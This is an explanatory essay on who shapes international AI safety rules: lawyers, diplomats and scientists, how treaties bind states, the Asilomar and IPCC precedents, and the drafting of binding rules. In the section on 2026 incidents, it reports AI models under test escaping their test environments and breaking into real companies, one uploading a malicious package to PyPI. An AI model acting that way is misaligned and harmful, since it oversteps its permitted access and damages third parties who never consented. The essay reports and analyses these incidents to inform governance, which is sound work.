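# Lawyers and Other Non-Scientists in International AI Safety Debates

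## What is international AI governance, and who takes part in it?

International AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and talks through which governments, companies and other organisations try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence when the effects reach beyond one country. It includes everything from binding treaties to the closing statements of summits. *Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023) defines the research field broadly as the study and shaping of the norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions that affect AI systems, from research through to everyday use. It lists the important actors as AI laboratories and their chip suppliers, states, standard-setting bodies, international organisations, civil society and the media. Computer scientists lead the public argument about the dangers of AI, while lawyers, diplomats and policy specialists write and negotiate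 most of the governance texts.

### What AI safety covers, and why some of it crosses borders

AI safety is the study and reduction of serious harm from AI systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and help with making biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from a chatbot inventing facts to loss of control, where an AI system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks, such as lost jobs or weakened human judgement, come from very wide use of AI.

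Legal scholars define AI safety slightly differently. *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024) includes risks to the environment and to individual autonomy in its definition but does not mention employment. The difference matters when someone drafts a rule about "AI safety", because the rule applies only to the risks its definition includes.

Many AI problems stay inside one country. If a hiring program discriminates against applicants in one city, the national courts can deal with it. Other problems cross borders, partly because so few countries build the technology. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts under the UN General Assembly usually called the UN Scientific Panel, estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Companies in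 those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Most other states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such a model after release and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. A government that permits a dangerous release therefore permits it, in practice, for everyone else. A state that restrains its own companies also has reason to worry that its rivals will not do the same. Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, argued for common rules in an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*: "You want the other guy to follow some rules, and vice versa, right?"

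Until recently, most governments had no part in making international rules for AI. Fudan University, citing UN statistics, reports that 118 countries had joined none of the influential international processes on AI governance.

### The kinds of rule

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds those that formally accept it. It can have another title, such as "convention". According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, a text is a treaty if it is in writing, international law governs it, the parties are states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, and they intend to create legal rights and duties. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty on AI.

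Soft law consists of declarations, principles and codes that states or companies endorse without taking on a legal duty. Governments often choose the word "declaration" to signal this. For example, the Pax Silica declaration, which the United States launched in December 2025, is a non-binding text on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, count 24 signatories after a second meeting in June 2026. A signatory that ignored the text would break no law, though it might annoy its partners. Some declarations are binding, however. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, and provisions of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which its drafters did not mean to be binding, may have become so through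 custom. To know whether a declaration binds, one has to establish what its parties intended, which can be difficult.

A technical standard is a detailed specification of how to do or measure something. Specialists write standards, usually in a standards body, and following them is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage the AI systems it develops or uses.

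National law, or the law of a bloc of states, can also have effects abroad. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever it is based, so a developer in California must comply or stay out of that market. Such laws don't need foreign governments' consent, which makes them quick by international standards, but their reach depends on how much companies want access to the market. Lawmakers can also change them without other countries' agreement. In 2026 the EU delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, though its transparency rules took effect in August.

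These instruments overlap, and nobody designed them as a system. UN statements from July 2026, reported in IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), added government purchasing rules and bilateral agreements to the list. They described the overall arrangement as uneven, with the countries most exposed to AI having the least say. The UN Scientific Panel counted dozens of instruments on ethics and human rights alone, and found that they rarely include ways to measure whether they work in practice.

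Law is only one part of governance. In the United Nations University's *We Keep Debating AI Law and AI Governance Separately*, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, writes that law assigns liability, protects rights and gives people a way to challenge decisions, while governance works earlier, on design, incentives and oversight. His claim that law typically arrives after the harm seems too narrow, since the AI Act puts duties on developers before anything has gone wrong, and Arbel and colleagues list familiarity with rules that apply before the event, as well as after it, among a lawyer's advantages. But Marwala is right that governance without legal authority is often impossible to enforce.

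### The people, by the work they do

Scientists assess what AI systems can do and how they fail. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, but the report makes no specific policy recommendations. The UN Scientific Panel similarly describes its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Tanner and colleagues report that its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The scientists deliberately leave the work of turning findings into rules to other people.

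Some of those people are government legal advisers, usually foreign ministry lawyers. They draft treaty language, check other delegations' drafts against their own country's constitution and existing obligations, and tell their colleagues what a given phrase would commit the state to. Diplomats negotiate on instructions from their capitals, trade concessions, and chair the meetings. The co-chairs of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, both ambassadors to the UN. By November 2026 new co-chairs were preparing the second session, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Politicians matter too, especially when their country hosts a summit. Switzerland will hold the next big AI summit, and NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI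 Summit In June 2027* reports that it has already set two priorities, prosperity for all and the trustworthy and safe use of AI.

Legal scholars interpret existing law and work out what new law might look like. In August 2023, more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met in San Francisco and drew up a list of unanswered questions, which Arbel and colleagues published the following year. Some are basic, such as whether a law should regulate the engineer, the company or the system, and when regulators should act if nobody knows how fast the technology will move.

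Company counsel are lawyers who work for AI developers. They advise on what the law requires, negotiate contracts with governments and other customers, and comment on draft legislation. Their employers are now closely involved in the diplomacy. For example, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other firms to a working lunch with national leaders at the June 2026 summit of the G7, a group of large advanced economies.

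Campaigners press for or against rules and submit comments when officials ask for them. The consultations before the Global Dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and infrastructure to use AI well, while most other groups put safety first. Journalists investigate and explain the issues, and occasionally serve on official bodies. Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate and co-founder of the news site Rappler, leads the UN Scientific Panel with Bengio, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded.

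### Three jobs that share the name "lawyer"

When a news story mentions "a lawyer" in these debates, the word may refer to any of three jobs, and the difference matters. One question that illustrates this is whether international law already obliges a state to stop a company on its territory from releasing a dangerous AI model.

In private, a good adviser to a state explains both the strengths and the weaknesses of the government's position, because the government needs to know both. In public, the same person defends whatever position the government has chosen, and their statements count as the state's view.

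An advocate's duty is to present the best arguable case for a client, which may be an AI company, a campaign group or a state in a court case. Leaving out the other side's arguments is not misconduct, since that side has its own advocate, but a listener who mistakes the speech for a neutral account of the law will miss those arguments.

An independent scholar has no client and publishes under their own name, and nobody has to follow what they write. Scholarship still has a modest official standing in international law, because the Statute of the International Court of Justice, as the United Nations Treaty Collection summarises it, lists the teachings of the most highly qualified writers as a secondary source, behind treaties, custom and general principles.

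One person may do all three jobs in a career. Of the eight legal academics who signed the 2024 research agenda, Alan Rozenshtein had been an attorney adviser in the national security division of the US Department of Justice, Chinmayi Sharma had worked at a telecommunications law firm, and Matthew Tokson had been a litigator at the law firm WilmerHale. A professor's title alone is therefore not enough to tell in what capacity the professor is speaking on a given occasion. It is safer to ask who is instructing and paying them.

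### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Suppose governments wanted a treaty forbidding the release of any AI model that can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. Campaigners would call this a red line, a use or behaviour of AI that an agreement would forbid outright. The procedure for making such a treaty comes largely from the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which states concluded in 1969 and the Foreign and Commonwealth Office published as the official British text in 1980.

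Treaty-making begins with a mandate, when the UN General Assembly, another international organisation or a group of governments decides to open talks and sets their subject. This stage is political, and the Vienna Convention has no rules for it, but the mandate limits what the talks can produce. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue for discussion, for example, so a treaty was never on its agenda. A chair, a secretariat or a group of experts then prepares a draft, and delegations negotiate the wording line by line. To adopt the text or commit the state, a delegate generally needs "full powers", a document in which the state authorises that person to act for it. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers don't need one. If someone without authority agrees to a text, the act has no legal effect unless the state confirms it later.

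Adoption settles a treaty's wording but does not bind any state to it. Under Article 9, all the states that took part in drawing up the text must consent to it. At an international conference, the text instead needs the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Many conferences choose consensus, under which a text is adopted only if no participating state formally objects. In our example, a single government with a large AI industry could then hold up the treaty.

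States then sign the treaty. A few treaties bind a state as soon as its representative signs, but important ones usually require a further step, and signing them shows only that the state is willing to continue the process, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, which looks after several treaties. Even so, until a signatory makes clear that it will not join, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges it to refrain from acts that would defeat the object and purpose of the treaty it signed. A government that signed the biological weapons text and then helped a company rush to release a forbidden model would risk breaching this rule.

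Ratification is the formal act by which a state that has signed a treaty accepts it as binding. It is separate from domestic approval, such as a vote in parliament, which normally comes first. Who gives that approval depends on the country. The Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022), describing the parallel procedure for states that join a human rights treaty without having signed it, lists parliament, the head of state, the government or some combination of these. Only the international act binds the state towards other states. The state normally performs it by giving a signed document to the treaty's depositary, often the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the official papers. If a state later finds a fault in its own approval procedure, it can escape the treaty on that ground only if the fault was obvious and concerned a domestic rule of fundamental importance. When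 ratifying, a state may also enter a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of certain provisions for itself, provided that the treaty does not prohibit it and the reservation is compatible with the treaty's purpose.

Even then, the treaty may not yet apply, because it must first enter into force. Most large treaties require a set number of ratifications for this, and if the text has no such clause, every negotiating state must consent. The Vienna Convention itself needed 35 ratifications. Britain ratified it in June 1971, but it did not enter into force until January 1980.

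From that day the parties must perform the treaty in good faith, and they cannot use their domestic law to justify breaking it. States that did not join have no obligations under it unless they consent or its rules become customary international law. This is a problem for AI, because a treaty that neither the United States nor China joined could have a hundred parties and still leave almost every leading developer outside the parties' territory.

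### The main forums, by the date each began

- 2017: AI for Good Global Summit, a regular meeting run by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.
- 2017: Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, which meets at the UN in Geneva.
- 2022: Committee on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, which negotiated the Framework Convention.
- May 2023: Hiroshima AI Process of the G7, the source of a voluntary code of conduct for developers.
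- October 2023: UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue in September 2024.
- November 2023: the AI summits, held so far at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, with Geneva next on 21–22 June 2027.
- February 2026: UN Scientific Panel, whose first report came out on 1 July 2026.
- July 2026: UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva, with a second session in New York in May 2027.
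- July 2026: World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative whose founding agreement 29 countries have signed.

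## Why should people without technical training have a say in AI safety?

The scientific assessments leave policy choices to others, but that alone doesn't show that lawyers and diplomats should make those choices, or that people who have never trained a model have anything useful to say about one. The usual defence of their role starts by distinguishing how likely a harm is from how much of it people should accept.

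### How likely, and how acceptable

Suppose testers agree that releasing a certain model would create a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an engineered outbreak that kills 10,000 people, or an average of ten deaths a year. The estimate would require biologists, security engineers and people who understand the model, and a lawyer would have little to add. But it doesn't settle whether to release the model. Two governments could accept the estimate and make different decisions without either making a scientific error. One might allow the release because it judges that faster medical research outweighs ten deaths a year. The other might refuse because the deaths, if they came, would come all at once, or because the people in danger never agreed to the risk while someone else profits.

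The general argument is that estimating the likelihood of a harm takes technical skill, but deciding whether that likelihood is acceptable also requires a view on what the benefits are worth, who should receive them, and who may expose whom to danger. Technical skill gives no special authority on those questions, so the person who knows most about the likelihood is one voice among many in deciding whether it is acceptable.

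Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, explains in *The Honest Broker* (2007) when facts can and can't settle a decision. If a tornado is approaching a building, everyone inside wants to survive, so a good forecast more or less settles what to do. In a dispute over abortion, more biology doesn't produce agreement, because the two sides disagree about values. Pielke distinguishes four roles for a scientist. A pure scientist publishes findings and takes no interest in their use. A science arbiter answers factual questions that decision-makers ask. An issue advocate argues for a particular policy, and an honest broker sets out the range of available policies and leaves the choice to others. Pielke accepts all four, and objects only to people who argue for a policy while claiming merely to report the science.

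Yoshua Bengio has acted as an arbiter, by chairing a report that recommends no policies, and as an advocate, by signing public letters that demand them. This is fine as long as listeners know which role he is in, just as they need to know whether a lawyer is speaking for a client. The honest broker's role is also harder to fill than it looks, because it requires knowing the policy options. A computer scientist may not know that a government can license a dangerous product, make its maker pay for accidents or ban it by treaty, or what each would involve.

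The argument's weak point is its assumption that likelihood is a purely technical matter. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gave a well-known counterexample in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972). He calculated that a direct experiment to detect a half-percent rise in mutations from a very low dose of radiation would need about eight billion mice. The question is factual, but no laboratory could answer it. The probability that humans lose control of an AI system looks similar, because nobody can release the same model a thousand times and count how often that happens. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists who accept a hypothesis must decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A tester who declares a model safe to release has therefore judged how much risk of error is acceptable.

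On balance this strengthens the case for outsiders, because they have reason to question a judgement of that kind even when it is expressed as a number. It also makes their job harder, because they can't simply start from the scientists' estimate. They need to know roughly how the testers arrived at it.

None of this is specific to lawyers, however. A law degree gives no more authority to decide what risk is acceptable than a computer science degree does. A delegate's authority comes from the government that sent them, and the case for including lawyers depends on a skill that the people with authority need.

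### When the scientists disagree

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is. In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio joined more than 1,000 other people in calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that could outperform humans at nearly every cognitive task. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* contrasts them with LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who thought large language models were overrated and heading for a dead end.

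By 2026 the debate had shifted to real incidents. That year, several developers disclosed that models under test had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. In October, Hinton, Bengio and about 400 others signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which warned of far more damaging incidents to come. LeCun did not sign. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, he has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than a threat to human existence.

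In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas developed a theory of how experts influence governments. He defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share certain values, agree on what causes what, use the same tests of whether a claim is valid, and want the same kind of policy. When governments are unsure how a problem works, they turn to such a network, and its members can then shape how states understand their own interests. Haas applied the idea to the ozone layer, where atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials helped bring about limits on the chemicals destroying it.

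The influence of an epistemic community, in Haas's sense, depends on its members agreeing, and AI researchers disagree on the largest question. They share methods, but Hinton and LeCun disagree about what today's systems could lead to, so they don't belong to one such community. There may be a smaller one around containment, the technical measures that keep a model inside its test environment. LeCun's diagnosis fits the signatories' remedy fairly well. If the break-ins were engineering failures, as he says, better containment is the obvious repair, and a government could require it without deciding who is right about extinction.

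Someone has to choose a policy while experts disagree, even though their disagreement doesn't qualify a foreign minister to say who is correct. That includes deciding who must prove their case, how much proof is enough and which precautions the country could later undo. Courts regularly make similar decisions. When two expert witnesses contradict each other, the judge relies on a rule about which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive, rather than doing new research. The supporters of the 2025 ban also gave the public a say, as they wanted the ban to last until there was both "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in".

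One danger is that non-specialists are bad at telling an even split among experts from a handful of dissenters. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, documents how a small group of scientists helped US industries keep arguments about tobacco and global warming alive long after most specialists had made up their minds. Comparing LeCun to those scientists would be unfair, because he is a leading figure in his field, but someone has to tell officials how widely each view is held. Governments therefore have good reason to pay for assessment reports as well as listen to famous individuals.

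### The people who bear the risk

Doctors usually know the odds of an operation better than the patient does, but the patient still decides. Supporters of public participation in AI safety extend this principle, arguing that people who may be harmed by a decision should be heard before others make it.

The 2026 incidents show that these people can include those whose companies are breached during AI tests. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real companies. A partner had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and the package reached 15 systems before it was removed. Two of the companies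 learned of the breach from Anthropic, and nobody had asked them whether they wanted to take part in a safety test.

The comparison with medicine is limited, because a patient consents only for their own body, while nobody can consent to a cyberattack on behalf of a whole city. It is also unclear whom to include. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that if everyone a decision might affect gets a vote, nearly everyone gets a vote on nearly everything. In practice, states speak for their populations and anyone else can make a written submission. This is a rather weak form of consent, particularly for people whose governments don't represent them well.

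Sometimes the people at risk also know things that the specialists don't. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive caesium fell on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and British officials restricted the sale of sheep. They first expected the restrictions to last about three weeks, but some farms stayed restricted for more than two decades. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that the scientists had relied on how caesium behaves in clay soils, whereas the hill soils were acid and peaty and kept passing it to the grass. The scientists largely ignored the farmers, who knew the land and how their flocks grazed.

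Harry Collins and Robert Evans, also sociologists, discuss this case in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), which asks how widely participation in technical decisions should extend. They distinguish people with no expertise from those with interactional expertise, who can hold an informed conversation with specialists but couldn't do their research, and those with contributory expertise, who can add to the field itself. In their view, the Cumbrian farmers had contributory expertise but no formal credentials. They also worried that enthusiasts for participation had forgotten that being affected by a decision does not make someone an expert.

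People without technical training in AI have different kinds of claim to a say in its safety. An engineer who runs a power grid knows how a failure there would spread, and should have a say in the risk assessment itself. A member of the public deserves a political hearing without having to demonstrate any expertise. A treaty lawyer has contributory expertise in law (the ability to do legal work), but needs interactional expertise in AI (the ability to discuss it competently with specialists) before anyone should rely on their drafts.

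### Asilomar, February 1975

Biologists working on recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms, once tried to write safety rules for their own field with a few lawyers present. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) recounts that in 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer to DNA from a common gut bacterium. Berg planned to put the result into living bacteria but held off after another scientist objected. In July 1974 a committee he led called for a voluntary halt to some experiments, and researchers everywhere observed it. The conference at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, was to advise on whether to end the halt and on what conditions.

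The law professor Roger Dworkin, who attended, left an unusually candid account in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978). He counts 82 American and 52 foreign scientists besides the organisers, 16 journalists and four lawyers. Three of the lawyers taught law. The fourth, Daniel Singer, practised in Washington, helped to run a bioethics institute and was married to Maxine Singer, one of the organisers. The most vocal group of scientists opposed to the research stayed away and sent an open letter demanding a role for the general public.

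The meeting lasted from Monday to Thursday. One lawyer spoke briefly on Monday, and the sessions after that were about the science. When someone raised a policy question from the floor, the organisers ignored it or postponed it to Wednesday night, when the other three lawyers each had 20 minutes. Singer talked about ethics and the social responsibility of scientists. Alexander Capron described how government might regulate the research, and criticised the audience for avoiding the policy questions they had come to answer. Dworkin covered compensation law and workplace safety rules, and told the scientists that they might be liable if their work injured anyone.

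The scientists reacted to the point about liability as if it were "novel, shocking, and frightening", though any lawyer would have found it elementary. Many assumed that the speaker opposed their research, but he had advised them to err on the side of regulating themselves too strictly if they wanted to avoid outside control. Time's *Doomsday* gave a similar account of the evening, saying that the lawyers shattered the serenity of the place.

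The drafters worked most of the night on the closing statement. The next morning several of them told Dworkin that the legal discussion had had "a major impact" on their thinking and on the text. Participants received the 2,500-word statement at 8.30 and had to finish by noon. Those who asked for more careful discussion of amendments were repeatedly told that the wording didn't have to be perfect because this was not a "legal" document. The biologist Joshua Lederberg complained that the organisers were railroading the meeting. A redrafted version became the basis for the guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Grace reports that following these guidelines became a condition of NIH funding. Although the drafters had thought they could be casual about its language, the text became the main legal control on the field.

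How much the lawyers changed is open to dispute. The remark about a major impact comes from one witness, who was also a speaker, and the same article includes a complaint that the organisers brought in the policy experts too late to have much effect. I think the two statements conflict less than they seem to.

As far as Dworkin knew, the drafters never asked the lawyers for help with the text, but the drafters had just learned that they could be sued. If so, the lawyers' influence came from their warning rather than from any work on the wording. Grace lists legal liability among the factors that seem to have mattered, along with the cooperation of funders, the presence of the press and the fear of legislation, and it is hard to separate their effects.

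Historians have also questioned the standing of the Asilomar conference. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, asks how representative it was, given the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons. The organisers had excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of humans from the agenda. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* traces the concern back to a 1971 summer school in Sicily, where about eighty people discussed the hazards over beer until midnight, two years before the American meeting usually credited with raising them.

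The most useful lesson for AI is probably that the NIH could turn a scientists' statement into an enforceable rule because it paid for much of the research. Private companies pay for the most capable AI models, so no single funder could do the same today. It also helped that the rules were easy to change. The NIH relaxed them as evidence accumulated, and by 2015 they placed few constraints on research. Dworkin called the conference an exciting but ultimately unsatisfactory experiment, but he didn't claim that ordinary law would have done better, since legal institutions learn of new science late and can't control what happens abroad.

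### How the climate panel divides the work

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) brings scientists and governments together in a more orderly way. According to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments help choose the IPCC's questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while the experts assess the evidence, write the reports and are responsible for the conclusions.

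Approving a summary is slow because delegates go through the text line by line until no government objects to any sentence. The scientific authors are present to reject wording that the evidence doesn't support. Governments do not edit the much longer underlying report in this way. The main attraction of the method is that a government that has approved every line of a summary will find it awkward to dispute the science later.

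The approval process also lets governments remove what embarrasses them. In Berlin in April 2014, they took several figures that grouped countries by income out of the summary on cutting emissions, though the figures stayed in the full report. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead one of the report's chapters, complained publicly about the process. Each round of IPCC reports also takes six to seven years, and Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

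The UN Scientific Panel reports every year, and governments do not approve its text. When the panel was being founded, the negotiating bloc of developing countries wanted governments to have some link to it and more influence over nominations, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for political pressure. Oweke represented the developing countries' bloc before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, so he saw the argument from one side, but his account of the trade-off seems fair. The science loses credibility if governments interfere too much, but governments can ignore the result if they have no part in it.

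A seven-year cycle would be too slow for AI, where models change within months. The panel works faster, but without any state endorsing its findings, so diplomats have to argue afterwards, in the Global Dialogue or elsewhere, about what to accept.

### The objection from technical ignorance

The most serious objection to giving non-specialists a larger role is that people who don't understand a technology tend to fear and trust the wrong things about it, and when they write rules, everyone else has to live with their mistakes. There are good examples of this.

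In July 2017 the Australian government wanted messaging companies to give the police access to encrypted messages. When reporters asked whether this was mathematically possible, the prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, a former barrister, replied that the laws of mathematics were commendable but that the only law that applied in Australia was Australian law. Cryptographers had explained for years that criminals can also find any weakness the police can use, and passing a statute doesn't change that.

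Lawyers have also misjudged AI in their own work. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a claim against an airline in a New York federal court, the claimant's lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer who used it said he had thought it was a kind of search engine. In June 2023 the judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000. If a lawyer can't tell that a chatbot has made up a case in his own field, others can reasonably doubt his opinion on whether a model could escape from a test environment.

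One reply is that specialists make similar mistakes outside their own subject. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years. Five years later hospitals were still hiring them. Hinton knew a great deal about image recognition and much less about the rest of a radiologist's job. Similarly, judging the danger at Asilomar required expertise in virology, bacteriology and the epidemiology of infectious disease, which Grace thinks the participants probably lacked. Although this doesn't make lawyers any better at judging AI, it suggests that the important thing is to know the specific question, and a doctorate in computer science is only a rough guide to who does.

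People without technical training can contribute to AI safety because much of the work doesn't require predicting what a model can do. In *Fit for Deployment?*, Effoduh describes joining a red team, a group that attacks a system on purpose to find its faults, as a law professor among engineers in 2023. When the model made false statements about a living person, he thought of defamation. When the team extracted what looked like fragments of training data, he thought of the European right to have personal data erased. Engineers might have recorded both as "problematic outputs". But a model can also invent text that looks like a private record, so establishing a privacy breach depends on a technical finding that the lawyer can't make alone.

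People without technical training can also learn a field to some extent. Collins spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing physics research himself. In a test that *Nature* reported in 2006, he and a physicist answered the same questions about the field, and nine specialists tried to tell which answers came from the physicist. Seven couldn't decide and two chose Collins. He had acquired interactional expertise, but it took him far longer than a diplomat usually spends in one post. For most officials, having a technical adviser is more realistic. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco has offered something similar to academics, and Arbel and colleagues mention its interest in giving legal scholars technical support, including computing power.

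The scientists have gaps in their knowledge too. The biologists at Asilomar didn't know they could be sued. The forty experts on the UN panel had to write their own rules of procedure, and Oweke observes that most were unfamiliar with UN politics and procedure.

Part of the objection still holds. Non-specialists should not settle the technical premises of a rule, such as which models can carry out a cyberattack or whether a given test environment is secure. A minister who overrides the specialists on these questions will probably get them wrong. But it isn't clear that Turnbull's mistake came from ignorance, because his government employed cryptographers and could have asked them. Teaching officials more mathematics wouldn't help if they don't want to hear the answer.

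### What the scientists asked for in October 2026

The October 2026 letter shows how soon a technical proposal runs into legal questions. An early version carried 420 names, from 34 countries according to CNA, and InfoCom counted 499 within a week. The signatories made three requests:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should adopt strong containment at once, and should begin by disconnecting such models from the internet.
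- Governments and experts should help to set up an international body to standardise safe ways of giving models more access, and to record containment failures.
- Organisations must report security incidents that involve such failures to this body, which would eventually make them public.

CNA also reported that the signatories wanted independent oversight and considered voluntary industry commitments insufficient. Neither point appears in the letter. Oversight may follow from the letter's requests, but the difference between the report and the letter matters to anyone who cites the letter as evidence of what scientists have endorsed.

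The signatories called themselves "the undersigned scientists", although several were not scientists in the usual sense. BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come, scientists warn* (2026) names Catherine Régis, a law professor who helps lead research at the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist who advises the Canadian prime minister on AI. Paul De Hert, a law professor in Brussels, also signed. However, the experts the letter proposes to consult about the new body are specialists in AI and cybersecurity.

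As InfoCom points out, the letter has no legal force. A company can disconnect its models voluntarily, but making the "must" in the third request binding would require a law. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* notes that no federal law in the United States specifically governs these models. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters a few days before the letter came out that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems. An international body would have no power of its own over a company in California, so the United States would have to impose the duty to report, either under a treaty or by its own choice.

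Another difficulty is that the signatories want the reports for both learning and accountability, and those aims can conflict. Under international rules, air accident investigators look for causes and leave blame to others, partly because pilots and airlines speak more freely when their words won't be used against them. An AI company that reports a break-in to a public registry may be giving evidence to the victim's lawyers. If the law protects the report, the company has more reason to be honest, but the victim may find it harder to win compensation.

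## How does a lawyer turn a safety concern into a binding rule?

Many scientists and officials worry that companies may train very capable AI models without anyone outside checking their work. A treaty that only repeated this concern would be impossible to break, because it wouldn't specify who has to act, which models count as very capable, or what checking involves. To make a binding rule, a drafter has to decide whom it binds, what it covers, where the threshold lies, and what developers above it must do. The drafter must also decide who has to prove what, who checks, what happens after a breach, and how the rule can be changed later. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, describes this kind of work as turning "vague wish lists into concrete text".

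Even the choice of verb can affect whether a commitment is binding. In late September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary commitment. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt certain controls and audits. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks says any government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody can prove such a statement false. The accord uses the firmer "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly.

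Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more hopeful, arguing that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could punish a company that breaks a public promise. But this route also depends on the wording. A regulator would struggle to show that a company had broken its promise if the company had only said what it believed companies should do.

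### Whom the rule binds and what it covers

Before drafting a rule, a lawyer checks whether existing law already deals with the problem. Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* argues that existing international law applies to AI, since most of its rules don't depend on a particular technology, and warns that states might weaken existing standards to reach consensus on a new treaty. That is a reasonable argument against a general AI treaty. But a general duty to prevent harm doesn't specify which training runs a developer must report, or to whom, so unsupervised training seems to need its own rule.

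The EU's AI Act binds companies directly. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, fall on the provider, roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. A company that trains a model and uses it only for its own research generally has no duties under the Act. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes. It therefore addresses only part of the original concern, which was about training rather than sales.

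A treaty binds states, and the states must then bind their companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty in fifteen articles. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Each state would promise not to carry out AI training above certain limits, and not to permit anyone within its jurisdiction to do so. To keep the second promise, each state would need a domestic law. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 statute that the United States passed to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies.

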